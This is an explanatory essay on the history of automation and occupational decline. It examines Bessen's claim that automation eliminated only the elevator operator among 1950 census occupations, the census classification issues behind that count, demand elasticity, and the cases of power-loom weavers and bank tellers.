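# Occupations that vanished: what elevator operators, human computers and telephone operators teach about automation

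## What it means for an occupation to disappear

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. During the twentieth century, it replaced the workers in some very large workplaces. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, count telephone operator among the most common jobs for American women in 1920. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, replaced them with mechanical switches across more than half of its network. Office buildings that had employed an operator in every elevator began changing to push buttons in the 1950s. Laboratories and government offices employed rooms full of human computers, who did calculations by hand or with a desk calculator, until electronic computers took over the work.

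By the best-known count, automation has hardly ever ended an occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census forward to 2010. He attributed the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Popular lists are much longer. loveMONEY's *28 once-popular jobs that have disappeared forever* includes human computers and the operators of Linotype machines, which newspapers used to set type. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of what an occupation is, when it has ended, and when automation is the cause.

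### Jobs, occupations and tasks

Government statisticians distinguish between a job and an occupation, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics guide to the official US list of occupations, defines a job as the set of activities that one individual performs, and an occupation as a group of similar jobs whose holders all perform certain defining tasks. A staff nurse on a coronary care unit, for example, is classified under "registered nurses". Statisticians also need to be able to find an occupation in their surveys, so a very small or scattered one may not be listed separately. The Census Bureau keeps its own list, which it revises every ten years. Each entry is called a census occupation category, and a kind of work can exist or disappear without ever having had one.

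*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. Counting out cash, for example, is one of the tasks in a bank teller's occupation. Employers could in principle hire a separate person for every task, but they mostly don't, and Bessen's explanation is that occupational skills are hard to learn in small pieces. Someone trained as a carpenter can do a range of related work, so it makes sense to hire that person for all of it.

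Because occupations are bundles, a machine can take a task and leave the occupation standing. Bessen counts an occupation as automated to some degree whenever machines take over one or more of its tasks, either by doing them outright or by cutting the labour they need. As long as people still do the rest, the automation is partial. Complete automation means that machines do every task, so that nobody works in the occupation any more. (Some economists apply the same words one level down. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, sorts single tasks into those suited to full and those suited to partial automation. A machine that fully automates one task has still only partially automated the occupation.)

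The distinction matters because complete automation destroys jobs by definition, whereas partial automation may not. If partial automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employers need as many workers as before. Forecasters have tended to confuse the two. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen pointed out that three years later none of the 37 had been completely automated.

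### Five ways a job can end or shrink

Complete automation is what most people have in mind when they worry about machines, and the elevator operator is the standard example. A few operators still work, however. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes Lee Bowser, who runs a 1926 elevator in Minnesota from Tuesday to Thursday. The occupation has still effectively disappeared, since few if any occupations would count as extinct if the number of remaining workers had to be exactly zero.

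Far more often, machines take over part of the work and demand doesn't grow enough to make up for it. Economists measure how demand responds to price by its elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen found in *Automation and Jobs* that employment in the US textile, steel and car industries rose alongside automation while demand was highly elastic, and fell once buyers had about as much as they wanted. How much of the job the machine takes over also matters. In the model of Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), a tool that automates a narrow set of tasks lets workers spend more time on their other tasks, which reduces job losses and may even reverse them. A technology that automates most of an occupation's tasks, as automatic telephone switching did, leaves workers few other tasks to move to, and demand for their labour drops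 sharply.

An occupation can shrink for a very long time without disappearing. AARP, the American organisation for older people, put the number of telephone operators in the United States at 4,800 in 2020. There are still typists, though they no longer use typewriters. The News International's *12 jobs AI could wipe out fastest by 2035* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of word processors and typists to fall by 34.4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, the steepest decline of any occupation it tracks. Even then, nearly two thirds of the jobs would still exist.

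Sometimes an occupation disappears because a new product replaces the old one. This is technological obsolescence. Bessen's example is the telegraph operator, who was no longer needed when people found other ways to send messages. Carriage makers are another example. Cars removed the need for carriages, rather than reducing the labour needed to make them, and created work for makers of car bodies.

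An occupation can also disappear without automation because demand for it falls. Boardinghouse keepers rented out rooms by the night or month and usually provided meals. The 1950 census listed them as an occupation, but the category was later dropped, which Bessen attributes simply to falling demand.

Finally, the work may survive but pass to somebody else. Airline check-in kiosks moved work from ticket agents to travellers, and typesetters lost work to graphic designers. Before the 1980s, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who pasted it up, and the page went back and forth for corrections. Desktop publishing software automated some of the typesetting and let designers make corrections on screen, so it became quicker for them to do the whole job. Employment of typesetters fell and employment of graphic designers rose. Because the work was both partly automated and transferred,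 this case doesn't fit neatly into one category.

### The passenger who presses the button

The economists Bessen and Autor describe the airport check-in kiosk in opposite ways. Bessen says it is "not an example of automation", because it changes who does the work without necessarily reducing the labour that each check-in takes, and might even increase that labour. Autor uses it as an example of a machine substituting for labour, since it assigns the seat and issues the boarding pass in place of an agent. Both descriptions are accurate, because the traveller and the machine each do some of the work the agent did.

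The same difficulty matters more for the elevator, because the elevator operator is the only entry in Bessen's count. Operatorless elevators, which passengers run themselves by pressing buttons, were called "self-service" when they were new. An undated item in Time's *Goods & Services* reported that the manufacturer Otis had made "self-service pushbutton cars" practical for busy office buildings. In Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, the historian Lee Gray describes how passengers who were used to watching an operator drive the car now had to take an active part in running it. Many found this hard. Westinghouse fitted some cars with a recorded voice that told people to press the button for their floor.

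Bessen's criterion, whether total human labour falls or merely moves, is a fairly good test of whether a machine or the passenger replaced the elevator operator. By that test, the elevator was automated. A rider who used to tell the operator a floor number now presses a button, which takes about the same effort, while the machine drives the car, stops it level with the floor and works the doors. At a self-service petrol pump, by contrast, the driver holds the nozzle just as the attendant used to, so most of the labour has only moved. The dial telephone is closer to the elevator, because callers dialled a number they had once spoken and switching equipment made the connection. The kiosk falls somewhere in between, and placing it more precisely would require timing the work.

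This is a judgement, though, and the number of occupations eliminated by automation depends on it. If all button-pressing counts as self-service, the elevator operator comes off the list and automation has eliminated no occupation since 1950. Someone who accepts Autor's view of the kiosk will see automation in many declines that Bessen would explain as a transfer of work.

### Three views of the record

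People draw three lessons from this history. The first is that automation is nearly always partial and often leaves jobs intact, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines usually take over only some of them. The second is that some jobs are safer than others, either because they are complex or because mistakes in them cause greater losses, including injury, legal liability and repairs. The third is that these protections only delay replacement, and that machines will eventually take over even the jobs they cannot do today or are not yet trusted with.

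Bessen, the main advocate of the idea that automation is mostly partial, also cites the complexity of jobs. In Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, Bessen calls the automation of entire jobs a "very unrealistic picture" of technology and of how complex human jobs are. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that is discussed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, similarly argues that AI can automate a task within a job, but that most jobs consist of tasks somebody has to perform together. The argument is strongest where one of those is a bottleneck task, which machines cannot yet do and without which the rest of the work has little value.

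Autor offers a mechanism for the delay before a task is automated. New tasks usually go to people first, because people can improvise when something unexpected happens. As they repeat the work, they turn it into a procedure, which eventually becomes explicit enough for an inflexible machine to follow. Tasks mostly move in this direction, from people to machines. Autor does not conclude that people will run out of work, since new products and techniques keep creating new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) goes further, with a mathematical model in which the share of tasks that machines perform approaches 100 per cent in the limit if the tasks in an economy are poor enough substitutes for one another.

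Replacement "in the limit" has no date, so one complete automation in sixty years does not rule it out. That record is good evidence that automation is usually partial, but it is also roughly what one would expect to see partway through a slow process of replacement. The earliest operatorless elevators were installed in private houses in the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Someone who took stock in 1950 would still have found elevator operators on the census list and might have thought their job was safe. However, a prediction of replacement "eventually" can never fail, and predictions with dates have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do.

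Some of the disagreement is about what the counts measure. A category can stay on a census list after nearly all its workers have gone, or be dropped for reasons unrelated to machines, so "one occupation out of 271" may be a weaker guide to what happened to workers than it seems.

Difficulty does not seem to protect a job much. Human computers did work that most people would find hard, yet elevator operators, whose work most people could learn, did not disappear long before them. Jobs in which mistakes are costly may be safer, but the evidence is ambiguous. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but ten years later, Chicago Booth Review reports, radiologists are in greater demand than before. This could be because a wrong diagnosis is so expensive that hospitals want a doctor to answer for it. It could equally be because reading scans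 is only one of a radiologist's tasks, or because an ageing population needs more scans.

The views also differ on what sets the pace of automation. Autor argues that technical ability alone does not, and gives the carmaker Nissan as an example. The same robots were available in Japan and India, but Nissan used them extensively in Japan and far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high.

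AI may also behave differently from earlier machines. In Autor's account, automation is delayed because people must first reduce a task to explicit rules, which takes time and has proved difficult for some work. A system that learns from examples may be able to skip this step. Bessen conceded in a 2016 column that recent experience does not necessarily predict the future and that new AI technologies might have a different effect. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review wrote that AI was changing work without making whole occupations disappear. An observer could have written the same about elevator automation in 1950, before the occupation of elevator operator disappeared.

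## The claim that automation has eliminated only one occupation, and the census lists behind it

Bessen's count takes up one paragraph and a footnote in a paper that is mostly about computers and employment since 1980. Bessen included it to show that automating tasks is different from automating whole occupations. Journalists, and more recently people arguing about AI, have since repeated it, often with a different date or total.

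### How Bessen counted

Following the 271 occupations from 1950 to 2010 is harder than it sounds, because the Census Bureau keeps rewriting its list. Meyer and Osborne (2005), in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations*, counted 287 occupations in 1950, 296 in 1960, 441 in 1970, 504 in both 1980 and 1990, and 543 in 2000. (Bessen's total for 1950 is sixteen lower than theirs. Leaving out the eleven lines that the 1950 census gave to different kinds of apprentice would close most of the gap, but that is only a guess.)

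Bessen linked the lists with a mapping by IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that makes census records from different years comparable. The mapping gives each occupation in a later census its nearest 1950 equivalent. It relies on Census Bureau studies in which staff coded the same people's jobs twice, once under the old list and once under the new one. IPUMS assigns each new occupation to the old category that held the largest share of its workers. For example, of the people coded as archivists and curators in 1970, 60 per cent would have counted as "miscellaneous social scientists" in 1960 and the other 40 per cent as part of a catch-all professional category. IPUMS therefore treats all archivists and curators as miscellaneous social scientists.

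This rule can make an occupation look extinct when it isn't. If the Census Bureau merges a small occupation into a large one, most people in the new category come from the large one. IPUMS then assigns everyone in the category to the large occupation, and the count for the small one drops to zero. Bessen knew that the Bureau combines occupations when they become too small, so he looked at every case where a 1950 occupation had a new name or had become part of a broader category. Many occupations had still disappeared, and Bessen then decided what had ended them.

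The last step was a judgement about causes, and readers can't check most of it because Bessen's paragraph names only three of the vanished occupations: boardinghouse keepers, telegraph operators and elevator operators. The mapping is also weakest in the later decades. IPUMS's *OCC1950*, the guide to the 1950-based codes, warns that the translation is "particularly problematic for 1980 onward", because the Bureau reorganised its list in 1980 and again in 2000. Bessen's comparison spans both changes. In a few extreme cases from 2000 onward, IPUMS staff used common sense instead of their systematic method. They don't claim that the content of any occupation stayed the same, although in their experience the meaning of occupational titles has changed less than people tend to think. The elevator operator is an easy case despite these problems, but the number of other occupations that disappeared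 is much less certain.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

Harthorne (2017), in *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950*, a short item for the news site Newser, reported that another 32 occupations had disappeared for lack of demand and that five had become technologically obsolete. Harthorne credited the business site Quartz, and Fox News ran the same text. Bessen's paragraph and footnote contain neither number. Both numbers may come from the Quartz article *Since the 1950s, just one profession out of 270 has disappeared*, which has a heading about what happened to the occupations on the 1950 list.

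If the figures are right, 38 occupations disappeared and automation ended one of them. One in 38 is still a small share, but it is a more useful figure than one in 271, because most of the 271 occupations didn't end and so provide no evidence about why occupations end.

The dates and totals also vary between retellings. The main Quartz article gives 270 occupations instead of 271 and calls Bessen a Harvard economist, and Harthorne repeated both mistakes. Quartz wrote of the last sixty years, while Harthorne wrote of the past 67, which extends the count to 2017, seven years after Bessen's ended. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated in the last 60* (2017), a republication of the Quartz article, describes the government as "removing" the other occupations from the census because of lack of demand or obsolescence. That wording conflates the end of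 a kind of work with an editorial change to a list. Charter later gave the figures correctly.

By 2026 the claim had expanded from occupations to job titles. The forum post *Why AI Can't Take Your Job* (SunkenCiv, 2026) repeats a YouTube video's description, which says that automation had eliminated exactly one of "every job title" in the census over the past 60 years. There was no census in 1966, sixty years before the post, and a census category is much broader than a job title. Some versions wrongly give the 1960 census as the starting point, although Bessen started from 1950.

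### What became of the occupations on the 1960 list

The 1960 list is only slightly longer than the 1950 one and contains all three of Bessen's examples. Social Explorer, a site that publishes census data, counts 297 specific occupations in it, one more than Meyer and Osborne do. The U.S. Census Bureau divided thirteen of these further, mainly by industry. It sorted people by their answers to the question "What kind of work was he doing?" and counted anyone with two jobs under the one that took more hours. The Bureau explained in *Changes Between the 1950 and 1960 Occupation and Industry Classifications* that it had adjusted the list to make it more useful, and acknowledged that this complicated comparisons between censuses.

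IPUMS's *1960 Occupation Codes* reproduces the whole list, from accountants and auditors to labourers. Some of the occupations on it had long been losing customers. Historical tables from the U.S. Census Bureau list 165,000 boardinghouse keepers in 1910, 30,000 in 1960 and 8,000 in 1970. Milliners, who made women's hats, fell from 100,000 in 1910 to 2,000 in 1970, probably largely because of fashion.

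Other occupations depended on a technology that was later replaced. The number of motormen on street, subway and elevated railways fell from 63,000 in 1920 to 8,000 in 1960. The number of blacksmiths fell from 21,000 to 10,000 during the 1960s, and Meyer and Osborne found no separate category for them after 1970.

However, many lines disappeared or changed only because the Bureau classified workers differently. Its tables show 378,000 attendants in car servicing and parking and 52,000 textile spinners for 1960, but no figure for either group for 1970. Both groups almost certainly kept working and were counted under other headings. The 1960 list has twelve lines for apprentices, and by 2000 there were none. The Bureau had counted apprentice electricians as electricians, for instance. Meyer and Osborne say they don't know why the apprentice categories were dropped. Chiropractors had their own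 line in 1960 and 1970 but later shared one with midwives.

Meyer and Osborne conclude that occupation categories came and went partly for technological reasons but "mostly because the category system was evolving". This is a good reason to distrust any count that assumes an occupation vanished because its category did. Bessen at least avoided the crudest version of that mistake by examining the renamed and merged categories separately.

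### Elevator operators beside telephone operators and typists

The Census Bureau's tables also show the number of people in some occupations from 1900 to 1970. The figures below are in thousands. Those from before 1940 are not strictly comparable with later ones. IPUMS explains that census takers used to record an occupation for anyone "gainfully employed" in the previous year, but from 1940 they asked about a particular week.

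| Year | Elevator operators | Telephone operators | Telegraph operators | Stenographers, typists and secretaries | Laundresses in private households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13 | 19 | 56 | 134 | 280 |
| 1910 | 25 | 98 | 66 | 387 | 513 |
| 1920 | 41 | 190 | 75 | 786 | 375 |
| 1930 | 68 | 249 | 68 | 1,097 | 344 |
| 1940 | 87 | 214 | 42 | 1,223 | 203 |
| 1950 | 97 | 375 | 36 | 1,661 | 76 |
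| 1960 | 77 | 372 | 21 | 2,313 | 41 |
| 1970 | 37 | 421 | 13 | 3,920 | 13 |

The number of elevator operators grew more than sevenfold in the first half of the twentieth century, then fell by over 60 per cent in the next twenty years. Bessen's starting year, 1950, happens to be the highest point in the series. Even then, only about one American worker in 600 ran an elevator.

The number of elevator operators had fallen by more than half before 1970, but the census category lasted longer. A code list published by the World Bank, which appears to follow the 1990 census scheme, still includes elevator operators, between janitors and pest control workers. Someone who counted missing categories in 1990 might therefore have found that automation had eliminated no occupations.

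Telephone operators, by contrast, were more numerous in 1970 than at any earlier census, despite decades of automatic switching, and their numbers collapsed only later. AARP's figure for 2020, 4,800, is about one per cent of the 1970 total. The two figures may not cover quite the same workers, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes projections for switchboard operators, according to The News International. But even if the true fall was somewhat smaller, the occupation has lost nearly all its workers, and Bessen does not count it as eliminated.

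Typists are harder to track because the Bureau's long series combines them with stenographers and secretaries, although the 1960 list has a separate line for each. The combined group had 3.9 million members in 1970 and was still growing fast. Today the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists "word processors and typists", and Bessen's method does not count a renamed occupation as vanished. That seems right, since people still do the work, but it also means that typists and telephone operators could lose almost all their remaining jobs without adding to the count of vanished occupations.

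### Work that the categories hide

A census category usually covers many job titles. NORC, a social research organisation in Chicago, drew its occupation codes for the 1970 census from an index of about 23,000 titles. That census had 441 categories, so each covered roughly fifty titles on average. The Linotype operators on loveMONEY's list of vanished jobs would have belonged under "compositors and typesetters", which also covered people who set type in other ways, so Linotype machines could go out of use without any change to the census list.

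The catch-all categories hide even more. In 1960, "clerical and kindred workers, not elsewhere classified" included four million people, about fifty times the number of elevator operators. A clerical job as common as running an elevator could have vanished from that category, and a comparison of census lists would not have shown it.

Human computers are the most important case. Neither the 1950 list nor the 1960 list has a line for people who did calculations for a living. The 1960 list does have lines for mathematicians, for statisticians and actuaries, for several kinds of technician and for office machine operators. The Bureau presumably counted human computers under one of those headings or in a catch-all line, depending on how they described their work. Because they had no category of their own, Bessen's method could not have detected their disappearance, however complete.

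So the figure of one is a minimum. Human computers, who did difficult work, are missing from the count because of how the Bureau drew up its list, which had nothing to do with how their work ended. Without them, the only occupation counted is one that was fairly easy to learn, and a reader might conclude that machines eliminate only simple jobs.

The count also depends on how the Bureau names its categories. Meyer and Osborne distinguish occupations defined by particular tasks or technologies, such as the blacksmith, from those defined by a service to other people, such as the nurse. New technology can end the first kind, but it usually changes the second kind from within. A nurse's duties have changed greatly, but the category has stayed the same. If the Bureau had listed elevator operators under a broader heading such as "building attendants", the count would probably have been zero.

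### Automation or obsolescence?

Bessen's verdict also depends on how one separates automation from obsolescence, and the line between them is not always clear. Bessen attributes the end of the telegraph operator to obsolescence, which is right if the product was the telegram. If the product was a fast message to somebody far away, people still buy a great many of them, and machines now send them without an operator, which looks much like automation. Bessen's narrower definition is more natural, since a telephone call is not a telegram sent by a machine. But an elevator without an operator is also a slightly different product from an elevator with one, and nobody calls that change obsolescence.

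Laundresses are a harder case for the count. More than half a million American women washed clothes in other people's homes in 1910, but by 1970 only 13,000 did. A washing machine does much of what a laundress did, though someone in the household has to load and unload it. Total labour falls, so by Bessen's criterion this looks like automation with a little self-service added, much like the modern elevator.

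There are other explanations. Some of the washing went to commercial laundries. The Census Bureau counted 132,000 laundry and dry-cleaning operatives in 1910 and 462,000 in 1950. Domestic service as a whole also shrank, from 1.9 million workers in 1910 to 1.1 million in 1970, though much more slowly than the number of laundresses. Bessen's paragraph doesn't mention laundresses, so we can't tell whether Bessen attributed their decline to falling demand or counted them in a surviving category of household workers. If their category had disappeared by 2010, one could reasonably argue that the count should be two.

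If automation had eliminated two or even five of the 271 occupations, that would still be very few. But people quote "exactly one" as though somebody had measured it, when it is one economist's reading of a few dozen ambiguous cases.

### What a count from 1950 leaves out

A trade that machines had already ended by 1950 was not on that year's census list, so it could not later disappear from it. Extending the comparison to earlier censuses would be difficult because, according to IPUMS, nineteenth-century classifications focused on where people worked rather than on what they did. The records might show that somebody worked for a railway but not what the job was. The Census Bureau adopted the modern arrangement only in 1940. Bessen's choice of 1950 is therefore sensible, but it leaves out the whole of the Industrial Revolution and the first decades of electric power.

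The count also leaves out occupations that appeared after 1950 and ended before 2010. There could be many of these, since MIT News reports that most American workers are in occupations that have become common only since 1940.

### How fast the mix of occupations changed

Economists can avoid some of these problems by measuring how employment shifts between occupations instead of counting only those that disappear. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) compared the occupational structure of the US labour market over nearly 150 years and found that it was most stable from 1990 to 2017. The years from 1940 to 1970 were much more disruptive because people were still leaving farming, manual work moved from the railways into factories, and office work grew rapidly. Farming provided 40 per cent of jobs at the start of the twentieth century and now provides less than two per cent. Production and manual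 jobs fell from nearly half of employment in 1960 to a fifth.

Counting only the jobs lost in shrinking occupations, the first fifteen years of this century were also calm, with about 70 per cent as many losses as in the first half of the twentieth century, but the 1990s were not. Losses then were nearly twice as high as in the years that followed, and similar to those of the 1960s and 1970s. Both measures can be right, because an economy can lose many jobs in some occupations without its overall structure changing much. Some of the losses in the 1990s could also be artificial, since the 2000 census brought one of the two major reorganisations of the occupation list.

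Both measures fit Bessen's finding that whole occupations seldom vanish, but they don't support the idea that little changed. The sixty years Bessen studied include two decades of the upheaval that Deming and colleagues describe. Between 1950 and 1970, the number of farmers, not counting hired hands or farm managers, fell from 4.3 million to 1.3 million. Because "farmers" stayed on the list, the count doesn't reflect this loss of three million. The number of elevator operators, the one occupation usually cited as eliminated, fell by 60,000 over the same twenty years.

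The calm may have ended since. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), Deming and Summers discussed the growth of online shopping, whose share of retail sales has more than doubled since 2015. Deming thought the pandemic had sped up a change that was coming anyway. Shops could cut many sales assistants as shopping moves online without the occupation disappearing.

Bessen's count is therefore good evidence that machines rarely take over all the work in a category as broad as a census occupation. It is a poor guide to how safe any particular worker's job is, because a person can lose a job to a machine even if the occupation survives. Headcounts are a better guide to that, and they depend heavily on how demand changes when a machine takes over part of the work.

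## Why automating most of a job can leave more people doing it

Bessen's best argument that automation often leaves jobs intact is that customers may buy much more of a product when automation makes it cheaper. If a machine takes over nine tenths of the work in making something, employers need only a tenth of the workers to make the same amount, but sales may grow enough that the remaining work employs as many people as before, or more.

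### The arithmetic

Bessen (2019) models this for a single industry in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. In a slightly simplified version, let a be the labour needed to make one unit of the product, such as a yard of cloth, with a = 1 before automation. Let e be the price elasticity of demand.

If firms compete and labour is their only cost, the price of a yard is proportional to a. The quantity that customers buy is then proportional to a^(−e). Employment is the number of yards multiplied by the labour in each yard, or a × a^(−e), which gives:

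employment ∝ a^(1−e)

Automation adds jobs if e is above one and removes them if it is below one. If e is exactly one, employment stays the same however much of the work machines take over.

Bessen estimates that during the nineteenth century machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, so a fell from 1 to 0.02. If e were 1.2, customers would buy about 109 times as much cloth, and since each yard would need a fiftieth of the labour, employment would roughly double. With the same machines but an e of 0.5, customers would buy only seven times as much cloth, and employment would fall to about 14 per cent of its old level.

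Assuming that labour is the only cost overstates how easily automation can add jobs. If wages are half the price of cloth and raw cotton is the other half, saving one per cent of the labour cuts the price by only half a per cent. Demand then needs an elasticity of at least two, rather than one, to keep employment from falling.

The formula also breaks down when automation is complete. With e at 1.2, the predicted number of workers keeps rising as a approaches zero, and becomes infinite at zero, when in fact nobody would have a job. Machines, power and materials still cost something, so the price never reaches zero and customers buy a finite amount, all of it made without labour. As Bessen puts it, demand stops affecting employment because "there isn't any demand for humans". Automating the last two per cent of the labour can therefore matter more to workers than automating the first 98, which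 is why Bessen emphasises how few census occupations machines have taken over completely.

### Power looms and weavers

*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) describes weaving task by task. A handloom weaver raised and lowered one set of threads, passed a shuttle between them, pushed the new thread into place and wound on the finished cloth. The first power looms did all of this, and a skilled weaver could tend two of them instead of one handloom.

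People still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and deal with shuttles that stuck or flew out of the loom. A loom stood idle until somebody had done so, and a new weaver might keep the looms running only 20 per cent of the time. Over the century, inventors made some of these tasks quicker or less frequent, and weavers got better at the rest. By 1902 a weaver ran seven or eight looms and produced over 25 times as much cloth in an hour as a handloom weaver had in 1802. (That is a saving of about 96 per cent, slightly less than Bessen's usual figure of 98. With an elasticity of 1.2, employment would still nearly double.)

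American manufacturers introduced the power loom in 1814, and Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the number of factory weaving jobs rose over the century. Weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers' in the century's last decades, because the skill of keeping several looms running had become more valuable. Some of the job growth was almost inevitable, since there were hardly any power-loom weavers at first and weaving was moving from homes into mills. Figures for the whole industry are better evidence. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Population and incomes were also growing, so cheaper cloth doesn't explain all of the increase in consumption.

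The people who gained these jobs were often not the ones who had lost the old ones. In *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) describes how demand for hand-loom weavers soared in Britain when factories mechanised spinning in the 1780s, because there was much more yarn to weave. Power looms then lowered the price of cloth, and the weavers' "golden age" ended in poverty and unemployment. The total number of weavers could have been rising while hand-loom weavers were being ruined.

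Most of the factory jobs later disappeared too. The US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

### Why demand becomes less elastic

The same kind of progress that had once added textile jobs was now removing them, and Bessen explains the change with an idea from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. People have many uses for a product and value some more than others. They will buy a first set of clothes even when cloth is expensive, but will buy curtains only when it is cheap. While the price is high, most uses aren't worth paying for, and a price cut makes many of them worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap enough for nearly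 every use, further cuts hardly increase sales.

A made-up example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. Suppose the value of people's uses for cloth is spread evenly between nothing and $10 a yard, and the price still depends only on labour.

| Price per yard | Share of uses worth buying cloth for | Elasticity of demand | Employment (highest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 10% | 9 | 36 |
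| $5.00 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| $1.00 | 90% | 0.11 | 36 |
| $0.10 | 99% | 0.01 | 4 |

Bessen shows that several other common distributions of the values give the same pattern. The estimated elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen calls these estimates very rough, but the drop is large in all three industries.

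The model follows employment in the three industries closely, but this is limited evidence for it because Bessen fitted its demand curves to the history they are meant to explain. Other data provide a more independent test. Demand for manufactured goods should by now be less elastic than demand for services, so computers should do more for employment outside manufacturing. Bessen checked this for 1984 to 2007 and found that computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in jobs in other industries.

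The model is harder to use for prediction. A mill owner in 1850 had no good way to tell when Americans would have enough cloth. Bessen limits the argument about AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets growing today may be saturated after that.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are probably the most popular modern example of the argument. Americans call the cash machine an automated teller machine, which suggests that it should have replaced them. The first one in the United States appeared in 1969, according to Brookings, but customers took time to get used to it. Citibank spent heavily on the machines in 1977, but most customers at one New York branch kept queuing for a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Banks had good reason to persist, since a transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07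 at the counter.

Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife (2015).

Bessen gives two reasons. First, the machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers a typical city branch needed, from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Second, the tellers' work changed. Machines handled much of the cash, while tellers spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services.

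These figures don't quite support the story, however. If each branch has 13 tellers instead of 20 and there are 43 per cent more branches, the total number of tellers falls by about 7 per cent. The formula gives an elasticity of roughly 0.8, slightly too low to keep employment steady. The national total could still have risen, because it covers different years and includes branches outside the cities, but the new city branches alone don't explain a rise.

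Cash machines were only part of the reason banks opened so many branches. American law had restricted banks from opening branches in other states, and these rules were loosening. Bessen said in remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* that banks wanted more branches "in part because of deregulation", and Autor also mentions it. Banks would presumably have opened some of the branches without the machines. If so, the machines created fewer teller jobs than the 43 per cent suggests, and may well have left the country with fewer tellers than it would otherwise have had. The case still shows that an occupation can lose a central task to a machine and go on employing as many people for decades.

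### What happened to tellers after 2010

Teller jobs then began to disappear, faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected. The table shows three of the bureau's counts next to the forecasts it made from them.

| Year | Tellers employed | Forecast for ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 560,000 | 567,300 |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 460,900 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 294,500 |

In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of bank tellers to rise slightly by 2020. Instead, the number fell by 39 per cent between 2010 and 2025, and it is already far below the bureau's later forecast for 2026. The bureau's current outlook, *Tellers*, projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. Banks will still have about 26,800 openings a year to replace tellers who leave. The median teller earned $43,030 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

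Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in bank teller jobs. Customers who can pay bills and deposit cheques on a phone have little reason to visit a branch, and the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since its peak in 2009. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. The financial crisis is a less likely cause, because banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, and teller jobs continued to decline after the banks had recovered.

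The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the closures mainly to online banking. It expects machines to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch too, since newer cash machines can issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches. In 2012 it gave another reason for slower growth, that some areas already had plenty of banks. So the market for branches may have been close to saturated before customers switched to banking on their phones.

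The usual lesson from tellers leaves out the long decline in their jobs that began around 2010. In August 2026 Fortune was still using tellers to show that automation can be less frightening than it looks, but its figures stop at 2010. Its narrower point, that a mid-career teller in the 1980s had little to fear from cash machines, holds up well. Someone who became a teller at 22 in 2005 was in a much worse position, because they were only 27 when the decline began.

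The reversal is consistent with Bessen's formula, which describes what happens when a product gets cheaper and nothing else changes. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but phones made them less necessary, which nobody could have predicted from an elasticity estimated in the earlier period. One could call the second change technological obsolescence, because a new way of banking replaced the branch visit, or automation, because software now does much of what the teller did. Either way, demand protected tellers from cash machines but not from phones, so an occupation's survival so far is weak evidence that it will survive further automation.

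### When another occupation gets the work

Even if demand for a product does not fall, the jobs may go to different people, as they did when desktop publishing moved work from typesetters to graphic designers.

A formula with one kind of worker can't show this, so Bessen also built a model with several occupations. It adds an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between occupations when their relative costs change. When software makes designers more productive, typesetters benefit from the extra demand for cheaper printed pages, but employers also give some of their work to designers. Typesetters lose overall if this substitution outweighs the growth in demand, as it evidently did here. Bessen suggests that word processing may have hurt typists in the same way, as managers began to type for themselves.

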